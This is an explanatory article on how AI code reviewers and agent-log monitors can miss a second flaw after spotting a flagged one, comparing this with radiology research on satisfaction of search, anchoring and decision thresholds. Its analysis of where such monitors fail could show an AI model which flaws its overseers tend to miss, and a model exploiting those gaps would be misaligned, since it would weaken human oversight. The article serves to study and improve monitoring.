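# Why AI reviewers can miss second flaws after checking the flagged ones

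## What does an AI reviewer do, and which two errors are in question?

An AI reviewer is a language model that reads a piece of work, or the record of what another AI system did, and reports the faults in it. It is also called a monitor, a judge or an auditor, depending on the job. Software companies use AI reviewers to check proposed changes to code, and researchers have tried them as referees for scientific papers. Organisations that test AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own by running commands and using other software, use AI reviewers to search the agents' logs. By October 2025, OpenAI's code reviewer was handling more than 100,000 changes a day from outside the company (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, 2025). The internet company Cloudflare ran about 131,000 AI reviews on its own code in one month (Cloudflare,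 *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale*, 2026).

A reviewer may report one fault in a piece of work and miss another that it would have caught in a fresh reading. Two errors could cause this. Radiologists use the term "satisfaction of search" for a reader's lower chance of finding one abnormality when another is present or has already been found. In prior-report anchoring, the reader's judgement shifts towards an earlier report, score or verdict. Both errors can look the same to an observer, since the only visible sign may be a flaw missing from the reviewer's list.

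### What the reviewer reads and returns

The basic input to code review is the diff, the lines that a proposed change adds and removes. A reviewer that sees only the diff is fast, but Trębacz and colleagues found that a model that had access to the whole project and could run code caught more critical problems and raised fewer spurious ones. However, *Improving LLM-Based Go Code Review through Issue-List Generation and Context Augmentation* (2026) reports signs that extra context can also make a model overlook issues it would otherwise catch.

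An AI reviewer usually returns a list of findings, sometimes with a verdict. Anthropic's product documentation, *Code Review*, describes several agents that each look for a different class of problem. A separate step checks their candidate findings against the code's behaviour, and those that pass appear as comments on particular lines, ranked by severity. Cloudflare runs up to seven specialised reviewers under a separate coordinator model that merges their findings, drops the speculative ones and decides whether to approve the change.

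Document review works in much the same way. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, used ten code modules, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. The reviewing model had to give a location, description, severity and error type for each finding. Some sessions included the original request along with the work, while others included only the work. Some took place in the conversation that had produced the work, and others started afresh.

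An agent's record, or transcript, is longer and messier. It typically holds the task instruction, the agent's running commentary, its tool calls and their outputs, and some transcripts are as long as a novel, according to the AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*. The reviewer of a transcript often answers only yes or no. In *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), monitors received a task and another model's solution and had to decide whether the solution contained misbehaviour. In one version of the test, they also had to quote the evidence.

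Some AI reviewers are designed to stop at the first fault, because one fault is enough to answer a yes-or-no question. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the British and American government institutes for AI testing and several other groups, lists early stopping among its good practices. For example, a scanner that looks for refusals can stop at the first one and skip the rest of the transcript. The guide's own worked example does not stop early, because an agent may refuse at first and comply later. Anyone counting missed second flaws first needs to know whether the reviewer was told to look for them.

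Flags and earlier verdicts reach the model as more text in its prompt. A flag is a mark or note from a person, a tool or another model indicating that a particular place may be faulty. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) built an audit prompt with a slot for notes from a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. Below the slot is a request for a final verdict of vulnerable or safe. Cloudflare's coordinator receives the comments on a change and any previous findings. When a programmer submits a revised version, it also receives the full text of its own last review.

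A reviewer can be given a score in the same way. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), one judge's prompt includes a previous judge's score as background data, and in *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers* (2026), a model that referees papers starts from a suggested score. Dubois and colleagues recommend giving the scanner context that may not be obvious from the transcript alone, such as the original score of an agent's run.

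A language model writes its answer piece by piece, and each piece depends on all the text before it, so the model also reads its own first finding while it produces the next. For a radiologist, spotting a shadow and reading a colleague's note about it are quite different experiences. The difference may be smaller for a model, but it is still worth separating the flaws it finds from the flaws it is told about.

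### One program, three situations

Suppose a 200-line program stores files that users upload. Line 40 copies the file's name into a block of memory with room for 64 characters, without checking that the name fits. Because of this missing bounds check, a longer name will overwrite adjacent memory, which an attacker may be able to exploit. Line 150 contains the database password in plain text, visible to anyone who can read the code. The two flaws are unrelated, but both fall within a security reviewer's job. Cloudflare's instructions to its security reviewer list hardcoded passwords and missing checks on untrusted input among the things to flag. Now suppose the reviewer reports the missing bounds check but not the password.

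The reviewer may have started from the bare program and found the bounds check itself. In that case, the miss may be an example of satisfaction of search. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (Wolfe, 2016) describes this as an effect in which finding target A can make an observer less likely to report target B than if only B had been there. To test for it, an experimenter repairs line 40 and runs the review again. If the reviewer reports the password in 80 of 100 readings of the repaired program but only 60 of 100 readings of the original, the other flaw has lowered detection by 20 percentage points. If the figure is 60 both times, the password is just hard to spot. This control is necessary because ordinary misses are common. In Song's experiment, two fresh reviews by the same model, pooled, matched only 42.7% of the planted errors.

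The term "satisfaction of search" implies that readers miss further targets because they are satisfied with one find and stop looking. That explanation is disputed, so some psychologists prefer the term "subsequent search misses," which doesn't imply a cause.

It is less clear which error has occurred when someone else has already flagged line 40. The prompt might contain the program and a static analyser's note about a possible overflow on that line. The reviewer may respond as if it had found the overflow itself and search less well for other flaws. Or it may treat the note as a report on the whole program and assume the password on line 150 is fine because the note doesn't mention it, which would still be anchoring on a prior report. Both errors can happen in the same reading.

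Researchers who study people and automation use the broader term "automation bias" when the flag comes from a machine. In their summary of that literature, Liu and Gao divide automation bias into errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss problems that the aid did not flag. Missing the password is an error of omission. It would be an error of commission if the analyser had wrongly reported a bounds check on line 40 and the reviewer had accepted the report. Omissions are a reasonable worry for models too, because in a small pilot by Liu and Gao, a model that worked through the analyser's points as a checklist then called more functions safe.

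Some reliance on an analyser is reasonable if it looks for passwords and seldom misses one, because finding none is then real evidence that there are none. One way to distinguish the two explanations is to tell the reviewer that the analyser checks only for memory errors, so the lack of a note on line 150 carries no information about passwords. If the reviewer understands this and still finds the password less often than it would without the flag, the search is the more likely cause.

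The remaining case is a verdict on the whole program with no line number attached, such as "approved" or a score of two out of five. Nobody has pointed to a flaw, so the reviewer has no finding to be satisfied with, and if its report changes with the verdict, the error is prior-report anchoring. The verdict can bias the report in either direction. After an approval, the reviewer might dismiss the password as a dummy value for testing, and after a rejection, it might report the password together with two complaints about sound code. The natural test is to keep the program fixed and vary the verdict. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* drew the earlier score at random so that it carried no information about the answer under review.

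Working systems mix these situations. Suppose Cloudflare's coordinator flags line 40 but misses the password. The programmer fixes line 40 and resubmits the program. The coordinator now has its previous review as input, with one flag that the fix has resolved and an overall judgement based only on that flag. If the previous review influences the new one, the coordinator may miss the password again, and the program will look finished because the first flaw has been fixed.

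### Recall, false positives and the decision threshold

Recall is the share of the real flaws that a reviewer reports. A report that includes the bounds check but not the password has a recall of one half. A false positive is a reported flaw that does not exist, such as a missing check on line 90 when the check is there on line 88. Yang and colleagues use the corresponding error rates for whole solutions. Their miss rate is the share of bad solutions that the monitor passes, and their false-positive rate is the share of good solutions that it flags. Measuring either rate requires knowing in advance which solutions are bad, so experimenters plant errors.

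Neither recall nor the miss rate can show on its own why a reviewer has reported less. A reviewer also has a decision threshold, which is how much evidence it requires before reporting a flaw. This is separate from how well it can tell flaws from sound work. For example, suppose a reviewer gives a suspicion score from 1 to 10 to ten functions with one flaw each and ten sound ones. The flawed functions get 10, 9, 9, 8, 7, 7, 6, 5, 5 and 3. The sound ones get 7, 6, 5, 5, 4, 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1. If the reviewer reports every function that scores 5 or higher, it reports nine flawed functions and four sound ones. If the threshold is 7, it reports six flawed functions and one sound one. Its recall drops from 90% to 60%, although the scores haven't changed.

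Signal detection theory, the branch of statistics that deals with such decisions, puts a number on the ability to discriminate, written d′. The formula is

d′ = z(recall) − z(false-positive rate),

where z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. It assumes that the scores of flawed and of sound work follow two bell curves of equal width, and d′ is the distance between their centres.

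| Reviewer | Flawed functions reported | Sound functions reported | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports from a score of 5 | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 1.53 |
| Reports from a score of 7 | 6 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 1.53 |
| Has become worse at telling them apart | 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.51 |

The bottom two rows have the same recall, so only the false positives separate a stricter reviewer from a worse one. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the single accuracy score that researchers usually report for AI judges on the same grounds, because it doesn't show whether a judge that rejects more work is better at detecting faults or just more likely to reject work whether or not it has any.

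People set the threshold in deployed reviewers. At low and medium effort, Anthropic's local review command reports only the findings it is most confident in, while higher settings widen coverage and include less certain ones. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues deliberately gave up some recall because, they argued, programmers stop using a noisy reviewer. They could adjust this tradeoff with instructions ranging from "only output the most critical and certain breaking issues" to a request for as many findings as possible. Cloudflare's reviewers average about 1.2 findings per review, which the company describes as deliberately low.

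A reviewer that reports the bounds check and omits the password may have failed to notice the password, or may have noticed it but not reported it because one serious flaw had raised its threshold for reporting others. Changing the instructions might fix the withholding but not the failure to notice. An experiment on missed second flaws therefore has to count false positives as well as misses, both with the other flaw present and with it repaired.

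### Why radiology is the comparison

In most laboratory studies of visual search, people look for one target that is either there or not. Radiologists, as Wolfe points out, cannot know how many abnormalities an image contains, and someone looking for lung cancer should also report a broken rib. Code reviewers don't know how many flaws there are either, so they can't tell from the number they have found whether the search is complete. Radiologists also often read images with an earlier report or a computer's marks at hand, so their work includes all three of the situations above.

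Radiology also has measurements of missed abnormalities. In daily practice, a miss may never be discovered, much as a password left in a program can go unnoticed for years. For decades, researchers have therefore run controlled experiments in which they know what each image contains and can compare readings with and without a further abnormality.

It is still a hypothesis that AI reviewers make the same errors as radiologists. A language model does not move a gaze across an image, so it may miss things for different reasons. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have run the radiologists' two-abnormality experiment on language models, and much of the evidence about them is indirect.

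## What have radiology experiments found about the second abnormality?

Radiologists wrote about this kind of miss for almost thirty years before anyone ran a controlled experiment on it. W. J. Tuddenham discussed it in a 1962 paper on how readers search X-ray images, and the name "satisfaction of search" goes back to M. J. Smith's 1967 book *Error and Variation in Diagnostic Radiology*. According to a 2021 review by Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”*, both believed that radiologists stop looking too early, as the name implies.

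Individual cases can't test this idea. Chotai, Gadwal and colleagues (2026), in *Why we still miss breast cancers*, describe a 48-year-old woman with a lump in her right breast. Her mammogram showed a dense mass there, and a later scan revealed another cancer in the left breast. A second look at the mammogram then found a faint asymmetry on the left that was missed the first time. Chotai and colleagues present the case as an example of satisfaction of search. It may well be one, but there was no reading of the same mammogram without the right-sided mass for comparison.

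### The same film with and without a nodule

Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (1990) made that comparison with chest films in *Satisfaction of Search in Diagnostic Radiology*. They measured how accurately readers detected "native" abnormalities, meaning those already on the film, before and after adding a simulated nodule, a small round spot of the kind a lung tumour can produce. The nodule never overlapped the native abnormality, which was physically identical in both versions. The researchers analysed only the responses about the native abnormality, so spotting the nodule did not raise a reader's measured accuracy.

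Most later radiology experiments copied this design. Adamo and colleagues explain that researchers chose nodules because they were among the few chest abnormalities researchers could simulate realistically. Much of the chest evidence therefore covers only one kind of added abnormality.

Readers in these experiments also rate their confidence in each finding. Counting the less confident reports along with the most confident ones raises both the share of real abnormalities found and the false positive rate. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots these two rates against each other. The area under the curve is 0.5 for a reader who guesses and 1 for one who separates abnormal from normal perfectly. A reader who only becomes stricter about what to report moves along the same curve, so the area doesn't change.

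In the 1990 experiment, the average area under the readers' individual curves was smaller with the nodule than without it (t = 2.364, p = 0.025). A related measure of the distance between normal and abnormal cases also fell (t = 2.648, p = 0.017). The evidence was weaker when the researchers pooled all the readers' ratings into one curve (p = 0.080 for the area and 0.047 for the distance). Berbaum and colleagues called the effect substantial, but the p-values show only how surprising such differences would be if the nodule had no effect, not how many abnormalities readers missed because of it.

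### Did readers see less or report less?

*Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography 2015* (Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues, 2015), a later paper from the same group, gives a better idea of the size of the effect and complicates the 1990 result. In its experiment, 20 radiologists read 64 digital chest images twice, once with and once without an added nodule. Half of the images contained another abnormality, such as a broken rib, a hernia or pneumonia. The nodule had no detectable influence on accuracy (p = 0.93), but it made the radiologists more reluctant to report the other abnormalities (p < 0.001).

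The researchers then reanalysed their film experiments from 1990 and 2000 with similar methods. They again found that the nodule reduced accuracy, and also found a shift in the decision threshold that they had not recognised in the early analyses. The table shows both sets of experiments at the strictest and most lenient confidence levels that readers used. False positives here are reports of abnormalities other than nodules.

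| Images and confidence level | Native abnormalities reported, without → with nodule | False positives, without → with nodule |
|---|---|---|
| Film, strictest | 44.3% → 38.9% | 4.3% → 5.3% |
| Film, most lenient | 59.7% → 51.9% | 32.8% → 24.7% |
| Digital, strictest | 22.5% → 18.6% | 5.6% → 3.3% |
| Digital, most lenient | 46.7% → 39.5% | 17.4% → 11.6% |

The losses range from about 4 to 8 percentage points. On film, at the strictest level, readers reported fewer real abnormalities but no fewer false positives, a pattern that a stricter threshold alone can't produce. In the digital experiment, they reported fewer of both at both levels. With the false-positive rate held at 10%, the radiologists would have reported almost the same share of the native abnormalities with the nodule (32.6%) as without it (32.9%).

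A chest CT study found a similar result. In *Satisfaction of Search from Detection of Pulmonary Nodules in Computed Tomography* (Caldwell, Ellingson and colleagues, 2013), 18 radiology residents and fellows read 70 CT examinations with and without added nodules. Half of the examinations had subtle native abnormalities and half had none. The researchers then replaced many of these with examinations whose abnormalities were easier to see, and 14 more residents and fellows read the new set. Readers missed more native abnormalities when nodules were present but also made fewer false-positive reports, and the area under the ROC curve did not change.

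*The Impact of Fatigue on Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography* (Krupinski, Berbaum and colleagues, 2017) later compared satisfaction of search with fatigue. Satisfaction of search lowered both true and false positives, whereas fatigue lowered true positives more than false ones.

It's not clear why the film experiments showed a loss of discrimination and the digital one did not. In the years between them, digital images replaced film, and CT and magnetic resonance scans became much more common. Berbaum and colleagues suggest that changes in education and practice may have altered the effect. The comparison across decades is also much less controlled than the comparison within each experiment, because the images differed as well as the technology. The drop in reporting is the more consistent finding, since the evidence for a drop in discrimination on chest images comes mainly from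 the film studies.

### Fractures in different parts of the body

The effect can also carry over from one image to another. For *Missed fractures resulting from satisfaction of search effect* (1994), Berbaum, El-Khoury and colleagues assembled 65 simulated trauma patients, each a series of radiographs taken from several real people but chosen to look like one person's. Forty-six of the series included a subtle fracture. The other radiographs in these series showed no fractures in one condition and included one with an additional fracture in the other.

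*Satisfaction of Search in Multi-Trauma Patients* (Berbaum, El-Khoury and colleagues, 2007) reports the same group's follow-up experiment, in which 12 radiology readers examined 70 simulated patients, each with images of three parts of the body. Readers had to find subtle fractures in the second and third parts, and the researchers varied whether the first part also had a fracture. Readers detected substantially fewer of the subtle fractures when the first images showed a minor fracture of an arm or leg (p < 0.01), which replicated the effect in bone radiology.

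The effect did not appear in a different group of 12 radiology readers or a group of 17 orthopaedic readers when the first images showed serious fractures of the neck or pelvis. This may be surprising, since a broken neck seems more likely than a cracked finger to take over a reader's attention. The type of image may also have mattered, because the minor fractures were on radiographs while the serious ones were usually on CT scans. By contrast, Adamo and colleagues describe trauma research from Berbaum's group in which the effect was smaller when both fractures were minor than when one was major. The seriousness of the first abnormality is therefore a poor guide to whether a reader will miss another.

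The effect also shrank when readers described aloud what they were attending to. In *Role of faulty decision making in the satisfaction of search effect* (Berbaum, Franken and colleagues, 2000), 20 observers did this while reading 58 chest radiographs with and without an added nodule. The researchers wanted to know whether readers missed abnormalities because of poor recognition or poor decisions, but the talking itself seems to have reduced the misses. Adamo and colleagues suggest that it may have made the readers more deliberate.

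### How to calculate the effect

The chest experiments compare all readings with the nodule against all readings without it, whether or not the reader noticed the nodule. Most explanations of the effect, however, concern what happens after a reader has found something. Let A be the added abnormality and B the one under test. The effect of finding A is then

effect = P(find B when B is alone) − P(find B when A is present and found),

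where P is the probability of each event.

For example, suppose radiologists read 100 films that show only a broken rib and report the rib in 70 of them. They then read copies of the same 100 films with a nodule added. They find the nodule in 80 copies and also report the rib in 44 of those 80, or 55%, so the effect is 70 − 55 = 15 percentage points. In the 20 copies where they miss the nodule, they report the rib 14 times, or 70%. Berbaum's method would count all 100 copies together, giving 58 reported ribs and a loss of 12 percentage points.

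The 15-point figure covers only readings in which the radiologist found the nodule. The 12-point figure measures how adding a nodule changes the average reading, including any influence on readers who never report it. Adamo and colleagues call this possible influence the "mere presence effect" and argue that researchers should separate it from misses that follow finding the first abnormality. That aim is reasonable, but the formula is easy to misuse.

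#### Some findings are harder to see

Ashman, Yu and Wolfman (2000) tested readers on bone radiographs from cases with several findings. *Perceptual errors in pediatric radiology* (Taylor, 2017) reports that readers detected about 78% of first findings but only about 40% of second and third findings. This 38-point gap doesn't show that finding one abnormality made readers miss the next, because the comparison didn't include the later abnormalities on their own, and they may have been harder to see anyway.

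But suppose every case has a displaced fracture and a hairline crack, which readers detect 78% and 40% of the time when each appears alone. Ashman's study would produce exactly the same figures even if neither fracture affected detection of the other. The finding that people notice or list first will often be the more obvious one. Adamo and colleagues note that the study was one of the rare radiology experiments on this effect that did not use identical images. Its figures are good evidence that readers miss many additional findings, but they can't show how many of those misses the first finding caused.

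#### Finding A selects readers and cases

Even with identical images, the formula can mislead because it counts only readings in which someone found A. Strong readers find A more often than weak ones, so they supply more of those readings.

Suppose a strong reader finds B alone in 80 of 100 films, and a weak reader finds it in 40 of 100. Their combined rate is 60%. When A is added to all the films, the strong reader finds A in 90 and the weak reader in 30. If finding A lowers each reader's chance of finding B by 10 percentage points, the strong reader finds B in 70% of those 90 films, which is 63, and the weak reader in 30% of those 30, which is 9. That makes 72 of the 120 readings where they found A, which is again 60%. The formula gives an effect of zero, although both readers got worse at finding B.

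Easy cases cause the same problem. If some films are unusually sharp, readers will find both A and B more often on them, so in a pooled comparison too many of the readings where A was found will come from those films. Calculating the effect separately for each reader removes differences between readers, and comparing each film with its own copy helps control for differences between films. Berbaum's method avoids this selection because it counts every reading, whether or not the reader found the nodule.

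#### The order of discovery matters too

Psychologists studying this problem usually had people search for T shapes among L shapes on a screen. Some psychologists counted only trials in which the person found target A before target B. This fits the idea of a "subsequent" miss, but it introduces a bias in the other direction.

Imagine 100 trials in which both targets are present and finding one has no influence on finding the other. People find A in 80 trials and B in 60, just as they would if each target were alone. They find both in 48 trials and only A in 32. In 30 of the 48 trials they find A first, and in the other 18 they find B first. An analyst who keeps only the trials where A was found first excludes those 18 successes but keeps all 32 failures, so B's detection rate becomes 30 out of 62, or 48%. The apparent 12-point loss, compared with 60% for B alone, comes entirely from excluding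 those 18 trials.

Adamo and colleagues recommend a correction by Becker and colleagues that calculates how often people should find B after A if the two finds were independent. With the letters used here, and with a common factor cancelled, the expected rate is

P(B) × r ÷ [P(B) × r + 1 − P(B)].

P(B) is the share of two-target trials in which people find B. Among the trials in which they find both targets, r is the share in which they find B after A. In the example, P(B) is 0.6 and r is 30 ÷ 48, or 0.625, so the expected rate is 48%. The observed rate is also 48%, so the apparent effect disappears.

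The choice of calculation considerably changes the size of the effect in real data. Adamo and colleagues applied four methods to one T-and-L experiment and compared the results using Cohen's d, which expresses a difference in units of its standard deviation. Counting trials in which people found A at any point gave 0.93. Requiring them to find A first raised this to 1.63, and adding matched displays lowered it only to 1.50. Becker's correction gave 0.95. The effect was statistically significant with all four methods, so the bias had only exaggerated it.

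### Virtual mammograms

The largest recent figure comes from Adamo, Roque and colleagues (2023), *Assessing satisfaction of search in virtual mammograms for experienced and novice searchers*. They recruited 34 people with breast-imaging experience at a radiology conference, mostly residents, fellows and radiologists, and 42 undergraduates with no such experience. The images were simulated breasts with up to two lesions, either masses or single specks of calcium. Each of the 15 images with two lesions also appeared in two near-identical versions, each with one of the lesions removed. Another seven images had no lesions.

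The participants found 52.2% of lesions that appeared alone but only 29.6% of those that were the second lesion in a pair. Experience did not change the size of this gap, but it did affect which lesions people missed. Undergraduates found 36.7% of second lesions of the same kind as the first and 18.9% of those of a different kind. The experienced group found 29.4% and 29.8%, respectively.

The matched images rule out the problem with Ashman's figures, but the bias from the order of discovery remains. A "second lesion" in this experiment is whichever lesion the participant didn't find first. If each lesion in a pair had an independent 52.2% chance of discovery, participants would find both in about 27% of pairs and at least one in about 77%. The rate for second lesions would then be 27 ÷ 77, or 35%, even though finding one lesion had no effect on finding the other. The observed 29.6% is about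 6 points below that 35%, compared with 23 points below 52.2%. This is only a rough estimate because it assumes that all lesions are equally easy to find and all participants equally skilled, but it suggests that much of the reported gap comes from how second lesions are counted.

It is also hard to tell whether the participants saw less or reported less. Their false-positive rate was lower on images with two lesions than on images with one (34.1% versus 51.4% for the experienced group), which might suggest a stricter threshold for reporting. But the researchers had told everyone to expect up to two lesions, so participants who had found the only lesion in an image still had a reason to look for another and click on something harmless. The setting was artificial in other ways too, since participants could not zoom in or adjust the contrast, and all the masses were copies of a single model.

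### Readings in clinical trials

Evidence from working radiologists is closer to practice but has weaker controls. In many cancer trials, independent radiologists centrally review patients' scans to decide whether the disease has progressed. Sharma, Kota and colleagues (2022), in *Satisfaction of search (SOS) error and new lesions identification on imaging*, examined such reviews from four trials, with 1,655 patients and 8,036 assessments at different times. Among patients whose disease had progressed, reviewers showed a statistically significant tendency to leave additional new lesions unmarked after detecting the progression.

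Sharma and colleagues attribute this to satisfaction of search, treating the finding of progression as the first abnormality. But they had no version of each scan with the progression removed, so the additional lesions may have been harder to see. The reviewers also had less reason to mark them, because under these trials' criteria one clear new lesion counts as progression, and marking more would not change the patient's category. A reviewer who stops after one may be doing what the task rewards, like the log scanners in the guide by Dubois and colleagues that stop at an agent's first refusal.

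## Why do human readers miss the second target?

Tuddenham and Smith believed that radiologists missed second abnormalities because they stopped looking. Later researchers proposed two other causes. Finding one abnormality may bias the reader towards more of the same kind, or it may take up memory and attention needed for the rest of the search. Adamo and colleagues conclude that all three explanations have some support and that none accounts for every miss.

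### Stopping early

In 1991, Berbaum's group timed radiologists reading chest films with and without an added nodule. The radiologists missed more of the other abnormalities when the nodule was there, but their total reading time did not differ significantly. If they had stopped at the first abnormality they found, they should have finished sooner on films with two, because finding either of two abnormalities should take less time than finding the only one. Wolfe cited Berbaum's work in 2016 as showing that the early-stopping explanation is wrong.

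However, total reading time can hide a cut in the time spent looking for other abnormalities, because a radiologist who finds a nodule spends extra seconds examining and reporting it. Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Satisfaction of search*, cite the 2013 chest CT experiment by Berbaum's group as an example. Readers spent an average of 9 seconds longer on the slices that contained the nodule and 12 seconds less on the remaining slices, so the total hardly changed. A 1995 study by Samuel and colleagues did find shorter total times on films with two abnormalities, but the result is hard to interpret because readers had at most 30 seconds per film and ran out of time on more than 80% of trials.

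Hollingworth and colleagues asked sixty people with no radiology training to look for semi-transparent "ghost" faces in pictures of forests and jungles. A scene could contain an easy face that stood out from its surroundings, a hard face that blended in, or both. Each two-face scene also had two copies, each with one face removed. To separate searching from reporting, the researchers measured search time without the seconds people spent reporting a face.

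Participants found 58.3% of the hard faces when they appeared alone and 48.1% when an easy face was also present. When participants missed the hard face, they searched for 16.5 seconds before giving up if it was alone, but only 12.8 seconds in total if they had found an easy face. They found the easy face after 3.4 seconds on average, then searched for about nine more. This is a milder form of early stopping than Tuddenham and Smith's theory suggests, and it fits an earlier eye-tracking experiment in which people rarely quit immediately after a first find.

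The 10-point loss counts every scene, so the order of discovery can't bias it. In a separate analysis, Hollingworth and colleagues included only scenes where people found the easy face first or found nothing else. The detection rate for hard faces was 46.2%, compared with the 55.4% expected from Becker's formula using the detection rate from one-face scenes. Adamo and colleagues present the method using the rate from two-face scenes instead. With that rate, the expected figure would be about 45% and the effect would disappear. But that version is a poor test here because participants found the easy face in 95% of the two-face scenes, so the two-face rate already includes almost all of any loss that finding it caused.

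People also differed greatly in how long they kept searching. After finding an easy face in a scene with no other target, the least persistent participant searched for another 2.4 seconds on average and the most persistent for 21.2. Those who searched for less time tended to miss more hard faces when an easy one was present (r = −0.32), though this accounts for only about a tenth of the variation between people. *Grabbing Your Attention* (Adamo, 2016) describes a similar correlation in searches for T shapes, which held even after controlling for how well each person sustained attention in a separate task.

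A smaller version of the ghost experiment with 18 radiologists gave similar results. They found 68.5% of hard faces when they appeared alone and 50.0% when an easy face was also present, and they ended their searches sooner after finding the easy one. However, the radiologists were looking for faces in forests, not reading medical scans. Search times also weren't randomly assigned in either group, so people who searched longer may have been more careful in other ways too. The study is good evidence that stopping early contributes to second-target misses, but it doesn't show how much in radiology.

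### How likely is a second target?

Stopping early can be a reasonable decision. Suppose 10% of images with one abnormality contain another, and 20 more seconds of searching would reveal 60% of those. If the reader spends the 20 seconds and finds nothing, the chance that a second abnormality remains is

0.1 × 0.4 ÷ (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9) = 4%.

If half of such images contained a second abnormality, the same fruitless search would still leave a 29% chance that one was present. A reader with other patients waiting has much more reason to move on when second abnormalities are rarer. *A Little Bit of History Repeating* (Cain, Biggs and colleagues, 2014) compares this to foraging, where the aim is to find the most targets per minute rather than to miss the fewest. That aim suits berry picking but not searching luggage for bombs.

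Readers' expectations affect detection even when they haven't already found a target. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* (Brunyé, Drew and colleagues, 2019) summarises experiments in which detection fell from about 93% to 70% when the share of images with a target dropped from 50% to 1%.

*Generalized "satisfaction of search"* (Fleck, Samei and Mitroff, 2010) reports ten experiments on expectation and outside pressure, using people with no training in professional search. These were the first experiments to show the effect outside radiology. In those described by innovations-report's *Contraband could hide in plain sight*, students looked for Ts among similar shapes. Some Ts were easy to see and others blended into the background. When both kinds were equally common, finding an easy T did not seem to hurt detection of a hard one. When easy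 Ts were two or three times as common, students tended to overlook the hard ones.

Time pressure also mattered. When Fleck and colleagues doubled the time limit, students took barely a second longer but became significantly more accurate. In other experiments, small pictures of bags along the top of the screen imitated a queue at an airport checkpoint. Students were worse at finding the second target when the researchers set a brisk pace, but not when the pace matched their performance during practice. The data showed no sign that students missed second targets because they stopped searching too soon, so expectation and pressure probably affect more than when people stop.

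Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2023) tested expectations about a second target more directly in *Probing Satisfaction of Search Using a Laboratory Analog of Medical Image Analysis*, by varying how often scenes contained two ghost faces. The drop in detection of hard faces was larger for people who rarely saw two-face scenes. A study that puts two targets in half of its images may therefore teach people to keep looking in a way that daily clinical work does not.

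Expectations can also guide where people look. Hartzell (2017), in *Expectations Influence Visual Search*, trained 36 students to associate a circle or a square with particular numbers and colours of targets. The students then saw one of these shapes as a cue before searching a display of 32 coloured letters. When the cue and the first target they found made another target seem unlikely, they searched for less time and missed more second targets. They also looked less often at letters in colours they didn't expect.

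Expectations can change the measured subsequent search miss effect without changing how often people find both targets. In *Great expectations*, instructions led one group to expect more targets than another. The groups found both targets in 53% and 56% of two-target displays, which was not a significant difference, but their subsequent search miss effects differed significantly. The effect is a comparison with single-target displays, so the instructions had presumably changed how well people did on those.

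### What eye tracking separates

A reader can fail to report an abnormality because they never look at it, look at it without recognising it, or recognise it and then dismiss it. Harold Kundel and Calvin Nodine used eye tracking to distinguish these errors in radiologists searching chest films for lung nodules. If the gaze never came within 2.8 degrees of a missed nodule, they called the miss a search error. If it stayed within that distance for less than 600 milliseconds, they called it a recognition error, and if it stayed longer, a decision error. Brunyé and colleagues report that about 30% of the misses were search errors, 25% recognition errors and 45% decision errors.

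Those figures are for missed nodules in general. For misses caused by another abnormality, the results depend heavily on the task. According to Adamo, radiologists in the 1995 chest-film study by Samuel and colleagues had never looked at the missed abnormality in only 8% of these misses. In a laboratory search for Ts, participants had never looked at the missed target in 55.2% of them. Adamo and colleagues suggest the difference may arise because radiologists know where abnormalities tend to appear, while laboratory targets are placed at random.

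The chest-film figure counts against the simplest version of early stopping, since radiologists had already looked at most of what they missed. Stopping early might still keep a reader from returning to a doubtful spot. But in a 1998 experiment, Berbaum's group found that radiologists looked at the native abnormality for about as long when a nodule had been added as when it hadn't. They apparently gave the abnormality the same amount of attention but reported it less often when the nodule was present.

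Telling recognition errors from decision errors is much harder. The 600-millisecond limit is a convention, and Hartzell describes a later rule of thumb of about 1,000 milliseconds. Some abnormalities also take longer to recognise than others, so a reader may look at a subtle fracture for a long time without recognising it as one. Berbaum's group counted fewer misses as decision errors when they classified them by radiologists' spoken comments than when they used looking time alone.

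By contrast, the later digital chest experiment suggested that readers had become stricter about what they reported, which would be a change in their decisions. Brunyé and colleagues treat this as a separate explanation from early stopping. But the two are hard to tell apart from reports alone, because a reader who stops sooner also has less time to make correct reports or false positives.

### Looking for more of the same

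According to the perceptual set theory, finding one target prepares people to notice others like it and makes them more likely to miss different ones. A radiologist who has found a fracture would then be more likely to spot another fracture than a tumour.

The strongest evidence comes from a simulated baggage-screening task by Biggs, Adamo and colleagues (2015), which used nearly 100 different targets, many more than most laboratory searches. People missed fewer second targets when these were identical to the first, such as two pistols, than when they were different. Sharing a colour or a category, such as a gun and its bullets, also helped, but less.

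But similarity can't explain the whole effect, because people also missed second targets that were identical to the first. Fleck and colleagues also found misses when both targets were equally hard to see. In another experiment, it made no difference whether two T shapes were rotated by the same amount, although rotation may be too minor a feature to create a bias.

The evidence from medical images is mixed. In the virtual mammogram experiment, similarity between the lesions helped undergraduates but not people with breast-imaging experience, perhaps because experience teaches readers to keep several kinds of abnormality in mind. Radiology studies of fractures are less informative about similarity because they compared injuries by severity, and two minor fractures may look nothing alike.

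### Memory and attention

According to the resource depletion theory, people miss the second target because they are still remembering where the first one was and what it looked like. This takes up working memory, the small store that holds information in use, and leaves less of it for the rest of the search. If this is right, anything that frees up working memory should reduce misses.

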